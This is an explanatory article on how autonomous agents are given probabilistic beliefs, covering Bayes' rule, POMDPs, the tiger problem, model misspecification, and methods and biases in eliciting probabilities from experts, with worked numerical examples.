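# How autonomous agents are given probabilistic beliefs, and what happens when those beliefs are wrong

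## What does it mean to give an agent beliefs?

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue an objective. Examples include delivery robots, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and programs that buy and sell shares. Such an agent rarely has complete information about its situation. A corridor may look like a corner in a robot's camera image, the robot's wheels may slip, and the person it is looking for may have left the building. Designers commonly give the agent probabilities so that it can plan despite this uncertainty. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that represent how likely each possible state of the world is, what each action is likely to do, and how reliable the sensors are. Researchers call these numbers the agent's beliefs. The term doesn't imply consciousness or understanding, and a program that stores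 a single probability has a belief in this sense.

Designers get an agent's probabilities by fitting them to data, asking experts, querying language models, or starting from a very general assumption that the agent corrects with experience. Whatever the source, a flawless planning method can still choose badly if its probabilities are inaccurate, and the calculation may not reveal the error.

The practice draws on two older traditions. Starting from a paper by Thomas Bayes published in 1763, philosophers and statisticians worked out what it means for a degree of confidence to be a probability. Operations researchers later studied how to plan when the state of a system is hidden, and computer scientists adapted their methods in the 1990s.

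### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

A subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this a degree of belief, or credence. For example, a person who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Someone can also have a credence about a one-off matter that has no frequency, such as whether a particular parcel is on the van. The parcel is either on the van or not, so a credence of 0.8 describes the believer's information about it.

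Most Bayesians accept two rules for credences. The first, probabilism, requires that the credences in a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities be non-negative and sum to 1, and that the credence in any broader claim equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Under the second, conditionalization, an agent that receives evidence sets its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. A remaining possibility that was twice as likely as another before the evidence is therefore still twice as likely afterwards.

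Bayes' rule is the formula that carries this out for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability after the update. The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to 1.

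Suppose that 1% of the pumps in a factory are faulty, and that an alarm goes off for 90% of faulty pumps and 5% of working ones. The probability that a pump is faulty and sets off the alarm is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that it is working and sets off the alarm is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. The posterior probability of a fault, given an alarm, is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. A maintenance robot that ignored the 1% prior and treated the alarm's 90% detection rate as the probability of a fault would take apart many working pumps.

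Bayes' rule does not determine the prior. Suppose a naturalist has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Whether the next raven is now more likely to be black depends on the prior, and the two rules permit priors under which the probability goes down. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, usually by applying some form of the principle of indifference, which spreads belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. But what counts as even depends on how the possibilities are described. Spreading belief evenly over a runner's possible speeds spreads it unevenly over the possible finishing times, and neither description is obviously the right one.

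If an agent gives a hypothesis a prior probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise that probability, because the right-hand side of Bayes' rule will always be zero.

### From beliefs to choices

Beliefs alone do not pick an action. The usual bridge is expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as a weighted average over its possible outcomes o:

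EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

An agent that follows the theory chooses the act with the highest total. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

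A second walker who assigns the three outcomes utilities of 4, 2 and 8 ranks them in the same order as the first. But leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the second walker should leave it even though the first should take it. The first walker should take the umbrella when the probability of rain exceeds one half, and the second only when it exceeds two thirds. Utilities therefore have to represent how much better one outcome is than another, and they also determine how accurate the probabilities need to be. The first walker should take the umbrella whether the forecast is 0.6 or 0.9, but the second should take it only at 0.9.

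One argument for representing beliefs as probabilities comes from betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay 75 dollars for a bet that returns 100 if the claim is true, and 30 dollars for a bet that returns 100 if it is false. Exactly one bet wins, so they lose 5 dollars either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that any set of betting odds that breaks the probability axioms permits a sure loss, while odds that obey them do not, given suitable limits on the bets. One reply is that an agent can decline to bet. A second argument, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, is that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents them. Critics answer that an agent's choices can fit this description without anything in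 the agent corresponding to it. This objection is weaker for an agent whose designer wrote in the probabilities by hand, but it applies in full to an agent that learned its behaviour by training, without anyone specifying probabilities.

### The parts of a model

The standard framework for an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the true state of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The account that brought it into general use in artificial intelligence is by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so that the earlier history adds nothing once the present state is fixed. After listing the actions open to the agent and the observations it can receive, the designer has to supply:

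- a set of states S, the ways the world might be;
- a prior over those states, b₀, the agent's belief before it has observed anything;
- a transition model T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation model O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate payoff of taking action a in state s.

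The transition and observation models together form the agent's world model. The rewards, or utilities, are separate. They represent what the designer wants, so observing how the world behaves can show that a transition probability is false but not that a reward is.

While it runs, the agent keeps a belief state b, a probability for each state of the world. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it computes a new belief in each state s′:

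b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts how likely s′ is after the action, before accounting for the observation. It adds up the probabilities of reaching s′ from each state the agent might have been in, weighted by the old belief in that state. The factor in front multiplies this prediction by the probability of the observation if the new state is s′. The division makes the new beliefs add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with a prediction step included, since the world may have changed between observations.

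Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction. A robot that runs into the end wall stays put. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10 for square 1, 0.45 for square 2 and 0.45 for square 4. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has learned that it is probably at the eastern end by moving east twice and not seeing the goal either time.

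A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the past that is relevant to future decisions, so the agent can discard its record of old actions and observations. A complete plan, or policy, is then a rule that assigns an action to every belief state. The agent chooses actions that gather information in the same way as actions that change the world, so an action that only yields information is worth taking when the better decisions it allows outweigh any loss from taking it.

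The belief state gives the true probabilities of the states, provided the agent computes it from what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a correct observation and transition model of the world". With an incorrect model, the same formula still produces numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and the planner uses them in the same way.

### The tiger problem

The same paper contains a small problem that has become a standard test case. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, with a penalty of 1 each time. Listening indicates the correct door with probability 0.85 and the wrong one with probability 0.15, and it does not move the tiger. When the agent opens a door, the game resets and the tiger is placed behind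 one of the two doors at random.

The prior is even: 0.5 for each door. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

If a second sound also comes from the left, the belief becomes

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

If the second sound had come from the right, it would have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of sounds heard from the left and the number heard from the right.

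Let p be the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. The expected payoff of opening the right-hand door is 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. If the agent decides only once and the alternative is to do nothing, for a payoff of zero, opening the door is worthwhile only when p is above 100/110, or about 0.91.

| Sounds from the left minus sounds from the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
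|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +9.4 |

After one sound, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, still well short of the certainty it needs to open a door, because the penalty for opening the tiger's door is ten times the reward for opening the other. In the original version, the agent cannot do nothing. With one move left, it must either open a door or listen, which has a reward of −1, so the threshold for opening a door is slightly lower, at 90%.

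Over a longer run, the agent must also consider what it could learn. With two or three moves left, the best plan always begins with listening, because opening a door erases what the agent knows about where the tiger is. For an endless series of games in which later rewards count for less, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the door on the side with fewer sounds. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required difference rose to five.

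The prior also affects how much evidence an agent needs before it acts. An agent might start out 90% sure that the tiger is on the right. After two sounds from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left has risen from 0.10 to 0.78, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected payoff of about −14. A third sound from the left raises the belief to 0.95 and makes opening the door worthwhile, whereas the agent with the even prior needed only two sounds.

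### How many numbers a model needs

With n states, m actions and k possible observations, the prior needs n − 1 numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1. The transition model needs m × n × (n − 1) and the observation model needs m × n × (k − 1). For the tiger problem, with two states, three actions and two observations, that makes 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 probabilities, plus six payoffs. Most of the 13 are trivial, because listening never moves the tiger and the two doors are symmetrical. A model with ten states, four actions and five observations needs 529 probabilities and 40 payoffs.

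Realistic problems need far larger models, because designers usually describe a state by a list of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give just over a million states, and a full transition table for one action would then hold more than a trillion entries. *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes* identifies this exponential growth as the reason even writing down a POMDP state by state is a problem. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman add that giving the machine a model is convenient where the dynamics are well defined, but that in some domains, regardless of size, it may be impossible to specify them fully.

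A Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities a designer has to specify. It is a graph in which arrows run to each variable from its direct causes or predecessors, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of their values. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Ten yes-or-no variables need 1,023 numbers if the designer lists every combination, but at most 40 if no variable has more than two incoming arrows. This reduction depends on the missing arrows being right, because wherever the designer omits an arrow, they assume that neither variable directly depends on the other. Someone still has to provide the numbers in the tables, often by questioning experts.

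### Truths the model cannot represent

An agent's probabilities can be wrong in two ways. The agent may give the truth too little weight, as the agent with the lopsided prior did in the tiger problem, or the truth may not be among the possibilities it can assign a probability to.

The second condition is called misspecification. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a statistical model as misspecified if no setting of its adjustable parameters matches the process that generated the data. The tiger agent considers two hypotheses, left and right, and assumes in both that listening is 85% accurate. If the real accuracy is 65%, or if the tiger paces between the two doors, neither hypothesis describes the world. A designer could fix the wrong accuracy by adding a hypothesis for each accuracy the agent might face, so that it could learn the right one from experience.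 To handle a pacing tiger, the agent would need a different transition model.

Jewson notes that in models with a finite number of parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as observations accumulate, so more data helps with a poor prior, but it generally does not fix a misspecified model. Jewson considers both faults common. Fully specifying a prior over continuous parameters takes infinitely many probability statements, more than anyone could elicit from a person, and large or purely observational data sets are hard to model correctly. Working statisticians use approximations of their ideal priors and models, and hope that their conclusions do not depend on the approximation.

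Realizability is the assumption that the true process is in the agent's hypothesis space, the set of possible worlds to which it can assign probability, and has a prior probability above zero. This assumption rules out misspecification. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so giving a hypothesis a prior of zero has the same effect as leaving it out. Any prior above zero is enough, even one in a million.

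Many mathematical guarantees about learning agents assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that no agent in the real world can satisfy this assumption. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and can model all of it, but a real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. Because it is smaller than that world, it cannot store even one accurate and fully detailed hypothesis about it. Most practical tasks don't require such a hypothesis. A tiger agent, for example, does well without a model of the tiger's digestion. But a model that leaves out such details is still, strictly, misspecified, so theorems that assume realizability don't cover it. Whether the agent performs well anyway has to be established case by case.

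*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that are part of the world they predict. It uses the name "grain of truth" for the requirement that an agent's mixture of possible universes include the real one, and describes this assumption as "a very powerful one". Since the real universe contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents like it, an agent that meets the requirement comes to predict its own behaviour and theirs consistently.

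### Whose uncertainty the prior expresses

In the tiger problem, a designer chose the agent's prior of 0.5 and may personally believe something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the agent's prior from the designer's beliefs in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Researchers commonly treat the prior as a distribution that the designer builds into the agent. Marklund and his coauthors point out that this makes the prior a component of the algorithm, like the planning method or the size of the memory, and it makes little sense to judge an agent by a standard that is one of its own parts. They therefore use "the prior" for the designer's or a third party's uncertainty about the world, and measure the agent's performance against it.

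The difference shows up even with two doors. Suppose a designer builds the tiger agent with a listening accuracy of 0.85, but thinks it equally likely that the microphone's accuracy is only 0.65. The agent hears two sounds from the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of +6.7 by the agent's probabilities, so it opens the door. The chance that two agreeing sounds are correct is only about 0.89 by the designer's probabilities, which gives the same act an expected payoff of −2.4. The agent has reasoned correctly from its beliefs, so it would score perfectly in an evaluation that used its own probabilities. This is why Marklund and colleagues, who study how misaligned agents might cause catastrophes, look for a standard outside the agent. The designer's beliefs may also be wrong, but they are at least independent of the agent being tested.

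Marklund and colleagues then divide the designer's uncertainty by its source. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of the facts, such as how often the microphone errs. Specification uncertainty can remain even when the designer knows the facts. Someone may know a building well enough to describe it completely, given enough time, and still not have written the description out as a program. Until they do, they are in effect uncertain which of many possible programs is correct. Testing the microphone reduces empirical uncertainty, but the designer can reduce specification uncertainty only by putting time and effort into the description.

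They allow both sources of uncertainty for the way the world changes and for its starting state. For the reward function, they allow only specification uncertainty, because they assume that people could in principle write down their own preferences if they had enough time. That assumption is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing expected utility, that it seems rationally permissible to have incomplete preferences, with no considered view about which of two options is better. If a designer's preferences have such gaps, spending more time on the specification would not uncover an existing reward function, and the designer would be making new decisions about part of what they write down.

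## How is a probability elicited from a human expert?

Designers often lack the data to fill in the tables of a Bayesian network. Databases tend to be incomplete or biased, and published research rarely reports the exact conditional probabilities a network needs, as Renooij (2001) explains in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*. Designers must then rely on an expert in the field, whose probabilities they obtain through a structured procedure called elicitation. A facilitator usually runs the session, defines each quantity precisely, gives the expert practice questions with known answers, and afterwards checks the numbers for contradictions.

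### Asking for a single probability

The quickest method is to ask directly, for example, "How likely is it that a patient with this kind of tumour can swallow only liquid food?" Many experts dislike answering with a number because it suggests more precision than they feel they have. The facilitator can instead ask them to put a cross on a line marked from 0 to 100. Some scales have words beside the marks, such as "improbable" at 15% and "expected" at 75%. Marking a scale is fast enough for eliciting large numbers of probabilities, but the answers tend to be inaccurate, because people favour the middle of the line and the scale is too coarse to distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

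Other methods infer the probability from a choice. In one, the expert chooses between a sum of money and a gamble that pays 10,000 dollars if the event happens and 1 dollar if it does not. The facilitator varies the sum until the expert has no preference. If that happens at x dollars, and the expert cares only about the average payout, then

x = 10,000 × p + 1 × (1 − p),

and the facilitator can solve for the probability p. An expert who believes that p is 0.4 should be indifferent at about 4,000 dollars. A cautious expert would accept less to avoid the risk. If the expert's utility for money is its square root, the point of indifference is about 1,650 dollars, and the facilitator wrongly infers a probability of 0.16.

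A reference lottery avoids this problem by having the expert choose between two lotteries with the same two prizes. In Renooij's example, one lottery pays a two-week holiday if a patient's tumour is longer than 6 cm, and a chocolate bar otherwise. The other pays the holiday with a probability that the facilitator sets, and the chocolate bar otherwise. The value of the prizes cancels out, so when the expert is indifferent between the lotteries, the facilitator's probability equals the expert's probability that the tumour is longer than 6 cm. Doctors may well find it distasteful to imagine winning a holiday because a patient is gravely ill.

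The probability wheel, which needs no prizes, is a disc with a red and a green section and a spinning pointer. The facilitator adjusts the red section until the expert thinks the pointer is as likely to land on red as the event is to happen. The red share of the disc is then the expert's probability for the event. Some experts realise that they are estimating the proportion of red, which brings back the problems of asking for a probability directly. Lotteries and wheels also take too long for a network with thousands of probabilities to elicit.

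### Asking for a whole distribution

Many quantities in a model can take a range of values, such as how long a broken lift stays out of service, which a hospital robot may need to know. For such a quantity, the facilitator asks the expert for quantiles, which are values that the quantity falls below with a given probability. The expert usually starts with the lowest and highest plausible values, to avoid fixing on a central figure too early. The expert then gives the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. Next, the expert splits the range below the median into two equally likely parts to get the lower quartile, and does the same above the median to get the upper quartile. In *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation*, Bockting (2026) advises against asking for means or variances, because people misjudge the mean of a lopsided distribution and find variances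 hard to interpret.

Suppose a building manager gives a median of 26 hours and quartiles of 20 and 35. The analyst picks a family of distributions and finds the member whose quantiles come closest to these answers, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the mean. The best fit is therefore:

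mean = (20 + 26 + 35) / 3 = 27

standard deviation = (35 − 20) / (2 × 0.674) ≈ 11.1

This curve has quartiles of 19.5 and 34.5 hours. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, fits these lopsided answers better. Applying the same two formulas to the logarithms gives a median of 26.3 hours and quartiles of 19.9 and 34.8.

Both curves match the manager's answers to within an hour, but they differ on long outages. The probability of an outage of more than 60 hours is about 0.15% under the normal distribution and 2.3% under the lognormal. The manager gave no estimate for 60 hours, so the difference comes from the analyst's choice of distribution. A careful facilitator tells the expert about such implications and asks whether they sound right. Asking for more quantiles than the curve needs also helps. The answers may then conflict slightly, but *Prior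 Knowledge Elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2024) notes that a curve fitted as a compromise between them may represent the expert's knowledge more faithfully.

### Rewarding honest answers

An expert may have a motive to misreport, such as wanting to appear decisive. A proper scoring rule is a reward or penalty for forecasts under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score. An expert who reports a probability q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If the expert actually believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

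p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the expert minimizes the expected penalty by reporting their true belief. Some other plausible penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, an expert whose true belief was 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

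The proof assumes that the expert is risk-neutral and so cares only about the average penalty. Suppose the expert receives 100 dollars minus 100 times the penalty, believes the probability is 0.8, and values an amount of money by its square root. An honest report pays 96 dollars if the event happens and 36 if it does not. A report of 0.74 pays about 93 or 45 dollars, and this expert prefers it because the two payments are closer together. Risk-averse experts shade their reports towards one half, and risk-seeking experts exaggerate. A designer can correct for this by letting the score set the chance of winning one fixed prize. An expert who maximises expected utility then wants the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to money.

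An honest expert may still know very little, so *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) distinguishes rewarding honesty from rewarding quality.

### Systematic errors in judgement

Overconfidence means stating probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges that are too narrow. *Expert Elicitation* covers 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 in which researchers asked experts about quantities from their own fields with known true values. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, or well calibrated, meaning roughly that the true values fell inside their stated ranges about as often as they should have. An expert can also fail this test without being overconfident, for example by guessing too high every time.

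Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to whatever number comes to mind first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Psychologists call this availability, and it leads people to overestimate the risk of plane crashes when plane crashes make the news more often than car crashes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants that occur more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people judged the first position more common for most of the five consonants.

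In another of their experiments, people read a description of a man from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description contained no information about his work, but their median estimate of the probability that he was an engineer was 50% rather than 30%. This is base-rate neglect, the same mistake as ignoring how rare faulty pumps are when an alarm goes off.

These experiments mostly tested laypeople on unfamiliar questions, so they don't show how large the same errors are among specialists. Facilitators can reduce the errors by warning experts about them and by asking for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should sum to 1. They can also ask how many out of 100 similar cases would turn out a certain way. This wording reduces some errors but fails for rare events. Cancer specialists who supplied probabilities for a Dutch treatment network often could not imagine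 100 patients with the same unusual combination of features.

### Pooling several opinions

With more than one expert, the designer must turn several distributions into one. A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, with weights that sum to 1.

A logarithmic pool multiplies them instead, after raising each to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

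f ∝ f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × … × fₙ^wₙ.

Suppose a hospital robot is looking for a nurse, and two colleagues with equal weights disagree about where the nurse is.

| | Ward | Corridor | Canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Second colleague | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The robot goes to the ward or the canteen under the linear pool, but to the corridor under the logarithmic pool. Both colleagues thought the corridor unlikely, but the logarithmic pool favours it because each of them gave the other's favourite a probability close to zero. If those probabilities had been exactly zero, the logarithmic pool would have given the corridor a probability of one. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) uses linear pooling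 to avoid such results.

Logarithmic pooling with fixed weights suits an agent that keeps learning, because the agent gets the same result whether it pools the experts' opinions and then updates on new evidence, or each expert updates first and the agent pools the results. Linear pooling generally lacks this property.

Averaging the experts' quantiles concentrates probability even more than logarithmic pooling does. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that a statistical test rejected the resulting distributions as inaccurate at the 5% level in 18 of 33 panels.

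### SHELF and the classical model

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet to agree on a probability distribution. They first practise on a toy problem, declare their interests and review the evidence. Each expert then privately gives a range, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers and shows the group all the curves. The experts explain their differences and try to settle on a single distribution. If they still disagree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe. The group then hears what the agreed curve implies and can revise it. For quantities that depend on one another, the current version of O'Hagan's *SHELF* materials includes an extension method, in which experts judge one quantity conditional on another.

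Discussion lets experts share knowledge and correct misunderstandings, but a dominant member may sway the others, and people may conform to avoid conflict. Roger Cooke's classical model does not require experts to agree. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of test questions, typically about ten, from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions or will learn them later.

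The analyst gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert with perfectly calibrated ranges would do at least as badly on the test questions. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, this probability is about 7% when three true values fall outside their ranges and about 9 in a million when seven do. The information score is higher for narrower distributions. The analyst then combines the experts' distributions in a linear pool, where each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their two scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a cut-off. Accuracy varies far more than information, so it largely determines the weights. In the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

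Williams and colleagues compared the two protocols with three neurologists and neurophysiologists who were helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test. On ten questions with known answers, the classical model's medians had the smallest average squared error (14.7, compared with 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights). SHELF did better on two measures that score the whole distribution. Three experts and ten questions are too few to show which protocol is better. Two of the experts had also helped write the funding application for the trial, which gave them a stake in its success.

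### Does weighting by performance help?

Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when they scored each panel on the same test questions that set its weights. A fairer check is to set the weights with some of the questions and score the panel on the rest. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Its combined score was on average 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times when they used the same questions for both steps.

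That combined score multiplies accuracy by information. On the held-out questions, the weighted panels scored higher because they gave narrower distributions, which were twice as informative as those of the equally weighted panels but only about 75% as statistically accurate. A designer worried about an overconfident agent might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Earlier checks were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weighting did better in nine, a result that was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same technique on 28 studies and found an advantage for performance weighting, then on 40 and found none.

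Cooke objects that leaving out one question to test the panel is biased against performance weighting. His example is a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. They did equally well, so they get equal weights, and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight. The combined probability of tails falls to 0.32, and the analyst then tests that forecast on the omitted tail. The bias is real, but the example is extreme because the two experts' errors are large and exactly opposite.

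Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the favourable analysis, so independent evidence matters more. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), a study of forecasting markets and similar systems, found that small groups of proven forecasters do better than larger crowds. That supports selecting people on their record, but not Cooke's particular formula. Nane and Cooke themselves found that panels weighted by another scoring rule did about as well on 6,761 forecasts with known answers. Scores also depended more on the question than on the expert, which makes it hard to rank experts from ten questions. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures of accuracy on 6,864 estimates and found that they behaved differently. Together, these findings support testing experts more strongly than they support any one way of turning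 the results into weights.

### Asking about observations instead of parameters

Experts often cannot judge a model's parameters, because many of them mean nothing outside the model. Mikkola and colleagues give the extreme example of a neural network with thousands of parameters. In predictive elicitation, the facilitator instead asks what the expert expects to observe, and the analyst looks for a prior that would produce those predictions.

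Different priors can produce the same predictions, though. Suppose a robot's journey times vary around an unknown average, and the expert's prediction for the next journey has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Its variance, 25, is the sum of the random variation between journeys and the expert's uncertainty about the average. The random variation could contribute 16 and the uncertainty 9, or the reverse. In the second case, the agent would revise its estimate of the average much more after its first few journeys.

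An analyst can distinguish the two splits by also asking the expert to predict the average of 100 journeys. Random variation almost cancels out in that average, so the expert's prediction would have a standard deviation of about 3 minutes under the first split and 4 under the second. In complicated models, analysts may not know which extra question to ask. Bockting describes a simple check in which they repeat the fit several times with the same answers. If the resulting priors differ, the answers did not determine the prior.

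### Inferring beliefs from past decisions

Falconer, Frank and colleagues, in *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, infer an expert's beliefs from decisions the expert has already made, instead of from an interview. In their parole example, they reason that a board refuses parole when it thinks a prisoner is likely to reoffend, so a model that predicts refusals should approximate the board's belief about reoffending. The expert needs no training in probability, and the decisions had real consequences, unlike choices between imaginary lotteries.

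The researchers fitted such a model to 9,580 first hearings in New York State, and it correctly predicted about 79% of decisions in cases not used to fit it. But the boards refused parole in 73% of the hearings, so always predicting refusal would have been right almost as often. When the researchers changed only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity, the inferred prior changed too, so the method can carry any prejudice in past decisions into the agent.

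A deeper difficulty is that a decision depends on utilities as well as beliefs. A board that refused parole whenever the risk of reoffending was above 30% would refuse every prisoner with a risk of 35%, and the method would infer that their probability of reoffending was close to 1. For one prisoner the fitted prior had a mean of 0.99, which may be a good estimate of how likely the board was to refuse parole but need not be the board's estimate of the risk. Falconer and colleagues do not test their priors against the board members' own probabilities, and they leave the accuracy of the method to future research.

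### Why designers seldom use these methods

Researchers have studied elicitation since the 1960s, but Mikkola and colleagues observe that only a tiny fraction of the people who build probabilistic models use tools such as SHELF. They suggest several reasons, based partly on their own experience. Most methods work only for one type of model, and the software does not connect to the programs that modellers already use. Testing a method properly requires recruiting busy experts for long, complicated tasks. Funders have seen no prominent success that would justify the expense, and researchers can't easily produce one without better tools.

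Many methods also elicit one quantity at a time, but models usually contain several that depend on one another. One standard way of describing those dependencies needs d(d + 1)/2 numbers for d parameters, or 210 numbers for 20 parameters. People find it difficult to judge even one of these numbers.

Newer work has improved the software. Bockting's method starts from a candidate prior, simulates the answers an expert with that prior would give, and adjusts the prior until they match the real expert's answers. Because it relies on simulation, it works with many types of model and with questions about either parameters or observations. A later version can also represent dependencies between parameters without assuming a standard family of distributions. Bockting has released the method as a free Python package called elicito. She has evaluated the method in simulation studies and lists tests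 on complex real-world problems as future work.

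## How do designers fill in a model that needs thousands of probabilities?

Even a medium-sized Bayesian network can need 4,000 probabilities. An expert who spends ten minutes on each reference lottery would need almost 670 hours to supply them. Designers therefore look for questions that experts can answer faster, or for a structure in which a few numbers determine the rest. Several well-documented attempts date from about 1999 to 2012.

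### The oesophageal cancer network

*Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes a Bayesian network that the team built with two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute to help doctors choose a treatment for each patient with cancer of the oesophagus. Around 2000, the institute treated some 80 of these patients a year. Doctors chose the treatment by a standard protocol, and about one in four patients developed complications from the treatment. The network had over 70 variables, such as the length of the tumour, and more than 4,000 conditional probabilities. The team started with the part that estimates how far the cancer has spread, which had about 40 variables and 900 probabilities.

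Drawing the graph was fairly easy, because the specialists could say what causes what. The numbers were much harder to get. Published papers often gave the probability of a symptom in people with a disease but not in people without it, and the network needed both. Other papers gave a probability in the wrong direction. A paper might report that 70% of patients with the cancer smoke, when the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. Bayes' rule converts one into the other only if the designer also knows how common smoking and the cancer are. Many papers studied a different population of patients or did not describe their patients properly, and none gave probabilities for stages of the disease that doctors cannot observe.

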